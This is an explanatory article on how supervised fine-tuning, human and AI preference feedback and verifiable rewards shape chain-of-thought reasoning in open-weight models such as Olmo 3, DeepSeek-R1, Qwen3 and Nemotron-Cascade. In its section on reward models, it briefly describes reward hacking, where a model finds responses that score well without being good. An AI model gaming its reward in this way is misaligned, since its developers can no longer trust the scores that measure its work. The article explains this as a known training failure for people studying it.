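# Shaping Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Open-Weight Language Models with Human Feedback and Supervised Fine-Tuning

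## Chain of thought, open weights and the two kinds of training

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before it gives its final answer. Many open-weight models, which anyone can download, now write one by default, and on a hard problem it can run to thousands of words. Developers train models to do this in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses, including their reasoning. In training on feedback, a person or an automated system judges which responses are better, and the model is trained to make those more likely. Both kinds of training affect how well a model reasons, how readable its reasoning is, whether it refuses dangerous requests, and whether the written steps accurately show how it reached its answer.

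### What the model writes

The standard illustration of chain of thought comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2022). The problem is how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a sample question with only its final answer, the model wrongly answered 27. When the sample answer included its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

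The way a language model produces text makes it easier to see why this helps. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the string, and repeats the process. A base model, which is trained only to predict text, does nothing else. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of the prompt "The capital of the United States is", which the model continues until it produces a special end token or runs out of room. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input, so by the time it reaches the answer to the apple problem, the input already contains the 3 and only one small addition remains.

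Wei and colleagues tested whether the reasoning steps mattered or whether it was enough for the model to write extra text before answering. When a model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts) wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, it did about as well as when it answered directly. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. So in that experiment the model used the steps. They also read 50 chains of thought that had led to correct answers, and all but two were logically sound. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a sound written argument need not describe the computation inside the model, and the paper leaves that question open.

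In 2022, chain-of-thought reasoning helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller ones wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Training has since extended the benefit to smaller models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the US-based Allen Institute for AI. The family's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scores 95% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

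Reasoning models of this kind use markers to separate the chain of thought from the answer. The template in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models use named channels instead, according to Nathan Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3, in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training (the training that follows the base model). Separate channels hold the analysis, the calls to outside tools, and the reply that the user sees. The markers let software hide the reasoning or grade the answer alone, but they are only a convention. The model produces the reasoning and the answer by the same token-by-token process, and it keeps to the format because training made it likely.

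### Supervised fine-tuning

An SFT example consists of a prompt $x$ and a response to imitate. For a reasoning model the response is a reasoning trace followed by an answer, joined into one string of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

The loss depends on the probability $p_\theta$ that the model gives to each token that actually comes next, given the prompt and the example up to that point. The higher that probability, the lower the loss. According to No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026), a loss of 2.3 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.1 on average, and a loss of 1.8 means about 0.165. The sum normally excludes the prompt's tokens, because the model should learn to respond to questions rather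 than write them.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) survey fine-tuning on chains of thought in *Putting on the Thinking Hats* and find that most developers place the reasoning before the answer, as here. Others put the answer first, which gives faster replies but prevents the answer from building on the reasoning steps.

The formula weights every token of the response equally, so when a trace is much longer than its answer, nearly all of the training goes into the trace. The loss measures only resemblance to the example, so the model is trained to reproduce mistaken steps as well as correct ones, and the loss does not depend on whether the steps led to the answer. The quality of the examples therefore matters a great deal, and their volume has grown quickly. Lambert puts the SFT data for Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, at about 300 million tokens, and the reasoning data for Olmo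 3 a year later at about 20 billion.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

SFT needs somebody to supply a good response. It is often easier to recognise one, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core reason why preference data works so well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgements into a training signal. The classic version is that of an OpenAI team, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They wanted a model that followed instructions, which is a different goal from predicting the next word of a web page. They hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses that the contractors had written. Then came the three steps that give the method its character:

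1. Collect comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs with a better and a worse member. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts.
2. Train a reward model. This is a language model whose last layer has made way for one that outputs a single number. Training pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the other, under an assumption about how judgements arise called the Bradley-Terry model.
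3. Optimise against it. The language model responds to fresh prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model limits how far it can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The contractors preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But they agreed with one another in only about 73% of comparisons, so the signal was noisy. Ouyang and colleagues also say that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

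### Reward models and verifiable rewards

Some tasks can be scored without guessing what people would prefer. Lambert's *Lecture 5* gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20. A reasoning model works through the candidates in its thinking block, keeps a running total and answers 77. A few lines of code compare that with the known answer and return a reward of 1. For a programming task, the check can be a unit test, a small program that runs the model's code and checks the result. An explanation of opportunity cost can't be checked this way, so its score has to come from a judgement of clarity and completeness.

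Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, set the two objectives side by side. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the language model, $y$ for its response and $r$ for the reward model. RLHF then seeks the parameters that achieve

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big],$$

the highest average score over the prompts. With a verifiable reward the model first writes a reasoning trace $z$, and the objective becomes

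$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; (z,y) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}\,\big],$$

where $y^*$ is the known answer and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. The trace $z$ does not appear inside the bracket. In this plain form the reward puts no direct pressure on what the reasoning contains, only on where it ends up.

A reward model is a learned approximation, so a model trained hard against it can find responses that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. For that reason, *DeepSeek-R1* uses automatic checks of the answer and format instead of learned reward models for reasoning tasks. It trains with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to one prompt. Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit but apply to fewer tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues found that open models trained mainly on checkable mathematics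 did worse than ordinary assistants on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests. They then combined the two ideas by having the model write a chain of thought first and scoring its final response with a reward model. This beat the same RLHF training without a chain of thought by 3 to 7 points on chat benchmarks, so reasoning can help even where no checkable answer exists.

### Whose feedback it is

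"Human feedback" now often comes from AI models. Lambert's *Lecture 7* estimates that one human preference judgement costs from one dollar to ten or more, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another of its models, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 assessed each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear average difference.

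Other developers use no judge. For the preference pairs behind Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues labelled responses from Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as better than those from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, without comparing the texts. The method is based on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), in which Geng, Ivison and colleagues rebuilt the preference data for Tülu 3. The original data had required about $10,000 worth of judgments from GPT-4o. The new data paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and always labelled the larger model's response as better. Training on these pairs matched the original's average score over eleven benchmarks, even though the smaller model will sometimes have written the better response. But those benchmarks largely test ability, so the matching score is weak evidence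 about what people would like.

Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are less noisy but more systematically biased. If so, a model trained on AI judgements may very reliably learn the judge's biases. Results from preference training are hard to interpret without knowing who or what supplied the preferences.

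### From 2022 to the reasoning models

Chain-of-thought prompting and RLHF for general-purpose assistants both date from early 2022. At that stage, users mostly elicited a chain of thought by showing a model worked examples. Researchers also tried training on reasoning that models had written, but Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning became practical only with the stronger base models of about 2024. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not release its weights.

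DeepSeek-R1 followed on January 20, 2025, with weights that anyone could download. Its precursor, R1-Zero, was trained from a base model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without any SFT. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, which is one reason the full R1 went through further stages that included SFT. More open-weight reasoning models came out that year, including Qwen 3 in April, which let users switch thinking on and off, and Olmo 3 in November. By the spring of 2026, the leading open releases were using the same kind of reasoning in long-running agents, which call tools and work through a task over many steps.

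### What open weights disclose

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and train further. Users can observe what the model does, including its full chain of thought, which closed services have largely stopped returning, but they may not be able to find out how training produced that behavior. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model, so outsiders cannot compare the model before and after its later training. When the base model's training data is unreleased, outsiders also cannot easily check whether it contained the test questions. If it did, later reinforcement learning can appear to teach the model something it is only recalling, and in such cases even spurious rewards have worked as well as correct ones.

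Olmo 3 belongs to a smaller group of fully open models. Its release includes the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how models choose between gambles, used the checkpoints to test Olmo 3 after SFT, after preference training with a method called DPO, and after the final reinforcement learning. The thinking and non-thinking versions already behaved differently after SFT, and the study tentatively identifies that stage as the main source of the difference. Finding this required the intermediate checkpoints. Even so, Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

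Outsiders can also retrain the models they download, without repeating the stage that takes the most computing, which is training the base model. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to make on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and about 47 of those days were spent on the base model. Bhaskar and colleagues, at two universities, carried out 40 training runs on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, with about 7,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

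The same freedom lets anyone undo a developer's training, on purpose or by accident. Geng and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, and fine-tuned it on responses from weaker models. Its average over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1, and its score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 fell from 24.9 to 8.9. When they instead used the same responses as the preferred answers in preference pairs, the average rose slightly above the original, to 64.5. The experiment concerned data quality and measured ability, not refusals or the honesty of the reasoning. But those behaviors depend on the same weights, and a developer who releases the weights cannot stop others from training the behaviors away.

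## Choosing the order of the training stages

A developer turning a base model into a reasoning model must choose which kinds of training to use and in what order. The order matters because each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and can undo some of its effects. Most published recipes begin with SFT on long reasoning traces, continue with reinforcement learning (RL) on verifiable rewards, and end with training on human preferences, though some of the best-documented open models are exceptions.

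### The common recipe and its variants

DeepSeek-R1 set the pattern for ordering the stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, describes R1's training as a loop. DeepSeek began with a small round of SFT on curated long-form reasoning, called a cold start, and then ran large-scale RL on reasoning tasks. It sampled responses from the resulting model, used the best ones for a second round of SFT, and finished with more RL, in which automatic checks scored the reasoning tasks and reward models scored general requests. Qwen3 went through a similar sequence, except that its second round of SFT taught the model to answer without thinking when asked.

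According to the guide, SFT comes first because imitation establishes the form of a response, and reinforcement then improves the judgement behind it. Starting with SFT also helps GRPO, which works by comparing responses to the same problem. If every response fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, and SFT makes it more likely that at least one succeeds.

| Model | Year | Order of stages after the base model |
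|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | SFT → verifiable rewards → SFT on selected outputs → RL with both verifiable rewards and reward models |
| Qwen3 (large models) | 2025 | SFT → verifiable rewards → SFT to add a non-thinking mode → general RL, including preferences |
| Llama-Nemotron | 2025 | SFT → verifiable rewards → RL for instruction following and preferences |
| MiniMax-M1 | 2025 | SFT → verifiable rewards, with reward-model tasks gradually mixed in |
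| Kimi K2 | 2025 | SFT → joint RL with verifiable rewards and self-critique |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | separate experts for reasoning, chat and agent work → distillation into one model |
| Olmo 3 Think | 2025 | SFT → DPO → RL, mainly on verifiable rewards |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 2025 | SFT → RLHF → RL for instruction following → mathematics → code → software engineering |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 2026 | SFT → RL for instruction following → multi-domain RL → distillation → RLHF → RL for long documents → code → software engineering |
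| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | one expert per domain, each with SFT → GRPO; then distillation into one model |
| ZAYA1-8B | 2026 | SFT → three stages of almost entirely verifiable RL → RL for chat, style and instruction following |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | SFT → nine RL experts → distillation into one model |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | two SFT stages → several stages of RL |
| K2-Horizon (375B, 7B and 3.7B) | 2026 | RL → SFT |
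| Limite 1B Violetto | 2026 | distillation → DPO → RL runs combined with short SFT stages |

Some models in the table follow the common recipe only loosely. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model without a long thinking mode, whose reasoning and preference training took place in a single joint stage. MiniMax also combined the two, adding tasks scored by a reward model while training on verifiable tasks continued. Smaller Qwen3 models skipped most of the pipeline. According to Lambert, they were trained first on the written outputs of larger models and then to match those models' token probabilities.

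The two releases from November 2026 depart furthest from the idea that SFT belongs at the start. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applies SFT to three models after RL. Two others in the family received SFT without RL, and the smallest received no SFT. *Limite 1B* (2026) returns to SFT late because its developers see SFT as the way to introduce a particular capability and RL as the way to sharpen it. After their early RL runs, they briefly trained the model on traces of up to 131,000 tokens, twice the length it had handled until then, and averaged the new weights with the old ones.

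### Preference training before or after verifiable rewards

Developers who train on preferences last want to build reasoning ability before adjusting how the model responds. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) says its order prioritizes extracting capability from verifiable signals, so most of the RL compute before the final stage went into mathematics, puzzles, code and synthetic environments. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads both images and text, makes the same argument. The model's developers ran 600 iterations on verifiable tasks to lay what they call logical foundations, then 300 iterations of RLHF.

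Another reason to put preference training after training on final-answer correctness is that checking the final answer does not measure tone or clarity. If the preference stage came first, a long run of correctness training might gradually undo what it taught.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report from NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) put RLHF first, before mathematics and code. They had originally used the reverse order, but switched because an RLHF-trained model started mathematics training from a higher level and needed fewer steps. They attribute this to shorter responses. After SFT, small and medium-sized models tended to ramble, and 15 to 20% of their responses to AIME problems were still unfinished after 32,000 tokens. RLHF cut repetition and verbosity, which left more room to reach an answer. It also raised their 8-billion-parameter thinking model from 56.7 to 67.3 on LiveCodeBench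 v6, a test of competitive programming, even though the RLHF prompts included no programming problems.

The feared loss of chat ability was small in their case. A related model, whose thinking mode can be turned on or off, scored 90.1 on the chat benchmark ArenaHard after RLHF and 87.9 after four more stages of RL, none of which focused on general chat. Wang and colleagues attribute the small drop partly to the way RL works. The model trains on responses it has just written, so earlier behaviors that still earn rewards keep appearing in the training data, whereas SFT on a new dataset replaces the old examples.

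Nobody seems to have published a matched comparison of the two orders, which would start from one SFT checkpoint, fix the prompts, rewards and number of updates, and swap only the two stages. Wang and colleagues come closest. They tried both orders, but they give no scores for the order they abandoned and do not say what else changed between the early study and the final recipe. They also report "much worse results" from swapping RLHF with the instruction-following stage, again without figures.

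That second finding did not hold for the successor model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moved instruction-following RL to the front and RLHF to the middle. Instruction-following RL rewards a model for meeting checkable demands, such as keeping a response under 200 words, and it can hurt the general quality of the writing. In the first model, RLHF had seriously damaged instruction following, so instruction-following RL had to come afterwards to repair it. RLHF barely affected instruction following in the second model, so it could come later and repair the writing.

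The second model was built from a different base model, with better SFT data and a reward model that reasons about two responses before scoring them. Its RLHF stage ran for about 30 steps, compared with about 800 for the first model, and included a penalty, dropped in the first, for drifting from the starting model. Any of these differences could explain why RLHF did less harm to the second model. Yang and colleagues conclude that no order is best for every model. They recommend finding out which stages interfere with each other and arranging them so that the most important skills suffer least. On the present evidence, a developer with a new base model should treat a published order as a first guess and run the full set of tests after every stage.

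The main benchmarks in both NVIDIA reports cover knowledge, mathematics, code, chat, instruction following and tool use. They do not show whether one order of training stages makes a model more honest in its reasoning or more likely to refuse dangerous requests.

### Training experts separately and merging them

Another way to reduce interference is to train the skills in separate models instead of one after another in the same model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training an expert model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. Each expert goes through SFT and then GRPO with rewards designed for its domain. A single student model then learns from all the experts through on-policy distillation.

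In ordinary distillation the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation the student writes the response and the teacher assesses it token by token. Yang and colleagues, who use the method in the middle of their sequence, define the training signal for token $y_t$ as

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and everything the student has written so far. Suppose the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.25 and the teacher would have given it 0.5. The signal is $\log 2$, about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it less than 0.25, the signal is negative. GRPO, by contrast, gives one score to a whole response, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens.

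Distillation's finer signal speeds up training. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, 52 steps of distillation raised the score on ArenaHard's hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of RLHF from the same starting point reached 80.7. The comparison somewhat favors distillation, because one of the teachers had itself been trained with RLHF and the step count excludes the compute used to train it. Their mathematics teacher was the checkpoint from immediately after SFT, which was already strong in mathematics. They note that some kinds of RL shorten the reasoning traces and can hurt mathematical performance. Distilling from the earlier checkpoint let them recover the performance lost during such training.

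The Chinese company Moonshot AI extended the idea in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter analysis, describes nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three intensities of reasoning. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes and Oratis, describes the same structure, with SFT before the nine teachers are trained and distillation afterward.

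Merging expert models makes the order of domains less important, but it may complicate the study of written reasoning. An expert trained on mathematics and one trained to operate software can pick up different reasoning habits, and the merged model may show whichever habits fit the task. Researchers who examine its reasoning on mathematics problems therefore can't assume that it reasons the same way when it operates software.

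### What each stage added to Olmo 3 Think

Olmo 3 Think follows the less common order, with preference pairs before RL. For the 7-billion-parameter version, Ettinger and colleagues report these scores:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, scored by a language model) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
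| Safety average | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

SFT accounts for most of the final score in every row. DPO then added 5.1 points in mathematics and 6.7 in chat, and RL added a further 1.9 and 1.5. The preference pairs contrasted a strong model's responses with a much weaker model's, so they carried information about ability as well as style. This may explain why DPO did more for mathematics than RL on checked answers. Ettinger and colleagues say that DPO improves the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone can provide and prepares it for RL.

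By contrast, instruction following fell by 2.0 points after DPO and rose by 12.3 after RL. Verifiable rewards suit this skill well because a program can check whether a response has the required number of paragraphs or avoids a forbidden word. Safety improved by 1.9 points after DPO and a further 3.0 after RL, but these scores are averages and could hide a change in over-refusal.

The table does not show the value of each stage on its own. RL started from a model that DPO had already improved, and it might have added more in mathematics if it had started from a weaker one. Its contribution also depends on how long it runs. The developers later continued RL on the 32-billion-parameter model and got better results. The last stage included general chat prompts as well as verifiable tasks, which probably helped the AlpacaEval score. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 1.9 points is little more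 than half a problem.

### Skipping supervised fine-tuning

Developers call running RL on a base model with no SFT stage "Zero" training, after DeepSeek's R1-Zero. This approach is practical because it needs problems with checkable answers but no written solutions to imitate. It is also useful for research because the effect of RL on the model's reasoning is easier to see without the influence of SFT.

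Others soon reproduced DeepSeek's result. Lambert identifies Open-Reasoner-Zero, from February 2025, as the first public release of data and code for such a run. It used PPO, an older and more general RL algorithm than GRPO, with simple rule-based rewards and no penalty for drifting from the base model. Its problem set later grew to 129,000 problems.

The name "RL-Zero" understates how much training the model has had before RL. Many developers finish training a base model with a phase called midtraining, which uses selected data of higher quality. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and thinking traces in that phase to prepare the model for later stages. Their RL-Zero models start from that base model, so they skip the separate SFT stage but have already been trained on worked reasoning. Lambert cites a finding from Xiaomi's MiMo model that the share of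 mathematics and code in earlier training also limits the performance RL can reach.

Ettinger and colleagues had published that earlier data, so they could remove problems that overlapped with it from the RL set. They then ran RL separately on mathematics, code, precise instruction following and a general mixture. The resulting family of models is meant for testing RL methods under known conditions. Their main reasoning model still uses SFT.

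Nearly all the models in the table of stage orders do the same. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without SFT, and its reasoning was hard to read, but DeepSeek processed and filtered its outputs into readable SFT examples for the cold start of the full R1.

### One model with a thinking switch, or two models

Long reasoning is slow and wasteful on an easy request, so developers usually offer a way to avoid it. Some train one model with two modes, while others, including the Olmo team, train two models from the same base. Olmo 3 Instruct has its own SFT, DPO and RL stages, which train it to give short, direct responses, and its preference data encourages brevity.

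A switch between thinking and non-thinking modes is a piece of formatting that the model learns to respond to during training. In Nemotron-Cascade, the user's message ends with a flag that turns thinking on or off, so the mode can change from one turn to the next. Nemotron-Cascade 2 has no flags. To turn thinking off, the software starts the model's reply with an empty reasoning block, and the model continues as though it had already finished reasoning.

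A single model with both thinking and non-thinking modes is simpler to release and serve than two separate models, but the modes can interfere with each other. Lambert says most labs found models that switch between modes quite difficult to train. Alibaba first released Qwen3 as a family with a switch, then went back to separate models. According to Wang and colleagues, the dedicated thinking models did significantly better than the combined models in thinking mode. The later models had also been developed further, so removing the switch may not explain the whole difference.

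In a closer test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on the same thinking data and gave one of them non-thinking responses as well. After SFT, the combined model scored 72.8 on AIME 2025 and the thinking-only model 71.6. Both scored 56.7 on LiveCodeBench v6. Wang and colleagues describe the two as level on reasoning tasks, which is fair for mathematics and competitive programming. But on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to repair real software, the combined model scored 26.1 and the thinking-only model 30.2, and the combined model was still about two points behind after RL on mathematics. A switch therefore doesn't have to reduce performance much, even in a small model, though it did reduce it somewhat here.

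The composition of the SFT data seems to determine whether a model switches reliably between thinking and non-thinking modes. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company SKT, explains that thinking examples are so much longer that they can dominate training, and the model then thinks even when the user has asked it not to. Other developers have limited the imbalance by holding reasoning text to 1.5 times the volume of the rest. SKT instead wrote both a thinking and a non-thinking response to every prompt, and it reports reliable switching even though thinking tokens outnumbered the rest by about 13 to 1. Pairing probably helps because the two examples share a prompt, so the model can use only the control marker to determine which response to give. SKT kept measuring confusion between the modes through the later stages because RL can weaken the distinction learned in SFT.

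A switch between modes also affects how those later stages should run. Wang and colleagues split the RLHF prompts for their combined model equally between the modes. Yang and colleagues tried RLHF in both modes for the model's successor and saw slight gains on some tests, but instruction following fell so far that later training could not fully restore it. They therefore ran RLHF in thinking mode only.

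Kimi K3 replaces the two-way choice with levels of effort. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced that maximum thinking would be the default at launch, with low and high settings to follow. The nine teachers fit this design because each domain has one teacher for each level of effort. The student can learn a shorter style from a teacher that RL has trained to reason briefly.

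## Collecting and filtering reasoning examples

People rarely write out thousands of words of working, so a teacher model usually supplies the reasoning trace and the answer in an SFT example. The developer chooses the prompts and the teacher, and decides what to throw away. The set behind the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think is a useful case to follow, because Ettinger and colleagues described in detail how they built it. It contains 2,268,468 examples:

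| Kind of prompt | Examples | Share | Main teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 956,835 | 42% | QwQ-32B |
| Code | 669,354 | 30% | QwQ-32B |
| Instructions with checkable demands | 358,915 | 16% | QwQ-32B |
| Multilingual | 98,597 | 4% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| General chat | 89,854 | 4% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Safety | 89,642 | 4% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Other | 5,271 | under 1% | DeepSeek-R1 |

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from Alibaba. Like DeepSeek-R1, it has open weights and shows its full chain of thought.

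### Finding the prompts

Most of Olmo 3's prompts came from public collections. The chat prompts include real users' messages to a chatbot, and the mathematics problems come mainly from OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset built by other researchers. The developers generated many of the prompts with checkable instructions from personas, short descriptions of imaginary people that vary the subject and tone.

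The most systematic evidence on which prompts work comes from the OpenThoughts team's *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 1,000 experiments. In a typical experiment, the team built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and averaged the model's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They changed one step of the process at a time and kept the best option before moving to the next.

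The source of the questions made a large difference. Among 27 sources of programming questions, the best led to an average score of 38.8 and the worst to 21.6. The best was a forum for code golf, a game of writing the shortest possible program. Whether a person or a model had written the questions mattered much less. Training on a model-written collection of mathematics questions led to a score of 58.8 on the mathematics tests, compared with 58.5 for a human-written collection.

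Combining many sources made the results worse. Using the two best sources of programming questions gave an average of 41.3, while spreading the same number of examples over the best sixteen gave 36.4. Guha and colleagues conclude that source quality matters more than diversity, at least for the skills they tested.

They also used a language model to select the most useful questions. For code, GPT-4o-mini rated each question's difficulty and they kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, GPT-4.1-mini answered every question and they kept those with the longest answers. Compared with random selection, these filters improved the average by about 6% for code and 4% for mathematics. Both filters favor problems that need a lot of reasoning, so the student model gets few examples of easy questions with short traces.

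### Choosing a teacher

Several experiments suggest that the strongest available model is not necessarily the best teacher. DeepSeek-R1 beats QwQ-32B by 23% on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam questions, and by smaller margins on other tests. Yet when Guha and colleagues compared the two as teachers, QwQ-32B's students scored higher, by 1.9 points with programming questions and 2.6 with mathematics questions.

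*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) also found, across a range of students, that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B. A very strong teacher could fail with a 3-billion-parameter student, and a 4-billion-parameter teacher could fail with a larger student. Neither size nor model family was a reliable guide for matching teachers to students.

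One reason may be that a student model copies a teacher's style more easily than its ability. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained students on different teachers' responses to the same prompts. The strongest teacher, Kimi K3, scored 27.0 on the study's main test, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of any student. A middling teacher produced the best student, at 22.8. The students' reasoning traces were about as long as their teachers', so Kimi K3's student matched its teacher's length but not its accuracy.

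If manner matters this much, a developer can look for a teacher whose writing the student already finds predictable. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) proposes a cheap test. Each candidate teacher rewords a sample of problems, and the untrained student's loss on the rewordings gives the teacher a score:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}_j\big[\mathcal{L}(x_j, y_{ij}; \theta_0)\big].$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is teacher $i$'s rewording of problem $x_j$, $\theta_0$ is the student's parameters before training, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the same kind of loss that SFT minimizes. In the paper's experiments, the teachers with the lowest scores trained the student best. The test doesn't require full reasoning traces or a training run.

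Another approach is to rewrite the traces to suit the student. *TraceForge* (2026) replaced a teacher's reasoning with traces in the style of the student's own model family, which raised scores on two coding tests by 3.7 and 7.1 points. A second comparison kept the teacher's answers fixed and changed only the method of writing the traces. The student scored about 60 on both tests with family-style traces and below 7 with the alternative. Such a large gap suggests that the alternative traces damaged the student rather than just teaching it less. Rewriting compromises honesty, though, because the student practises on reasoning composed to fit an existing answer, not the reasoning that produced it.

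### Sampling several traces per prompt

Good questions are scarce, but a teacher model can answer the same question many times. Guha and colleagues tested whether additional answers can replace new questions. Using science questions and a fixed number of examples, they got an average score of 35.5 with one answer per question and 35.7 with sixteen answers to each of far fewer questions. They therefore built the final OpenThoughts3 set from about 75,000 questions with sixteen answers each, or 1.2 million examples.

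Ettinger and colleagues kept this repetition for mathematics and sampled up to sixteen QwQ-32B responses for each of their own programming prompts. If a filter keeps only correct responses, and the teacher solves an easy problem in all sixteen attempts but a hard one only once, the filtered set contains sixteen traces for the easy problem and one for the hard one. Sampling more traces makes a hard problem more likely to appear in the set, but the set is still weighted towards problems the teacher solves easily.

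### What the filters select for

Olmo 3's developers removed examples with unclear or non-commercial licenses, and then applied several filters to the text itself.

**Unfinished traces.** OpenThoughts3 had cut its traces off at 16,000 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues used QwQ-32B to regenerate the unfinished ones with a limit of 32,000 tokens and discarded any that still did not finish, so the student model trains only on complete reasoning. This filter is more likely to remove the hardest problems, so raising the limit first was sensible.

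The developers used GPT-4.1 to write test cases for their own programming prompts and kept only responses that passed. For instructions with checkable requirements, they kept only responses that met those requirements. Like verifiable rewards, these checks don't assess the reasoning trace, so a response with muddled reasoning passes if its final program works.

**Repetition.** Reasoning models can get stuck repeating a passage, and a student trained on such loops may learn to produce them.

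A trace in which the teacher identifies itself as another company's model could teach Olmo to do the same, so the developers filtered out traces that name other model developers. Before training the 32-billion-parameter model, they tightened this filter and removed more irrelevant prompts, such as requests to generate photos. These changes removed another 14,552 examples.

**Unwanted language and politics.** They removed traces with too many Chinese characters, or whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values.

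The evidence that filtering for correctness helps is weak. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and used different filters to choose 31,600. Training on a random selection gave an average score of 41.6, training on answers verified by a GPT model gave 40.0, and training on all 63,200 gave 41.9. No filter did clearly better than using every answer in any of the three subjects, so they skipped filtering when they built OpenThoughts3. As a result, about a third of Olmo 3's SFT set consists of OpenThoughts3 mathematics traces whose final answers neither team describes checking.

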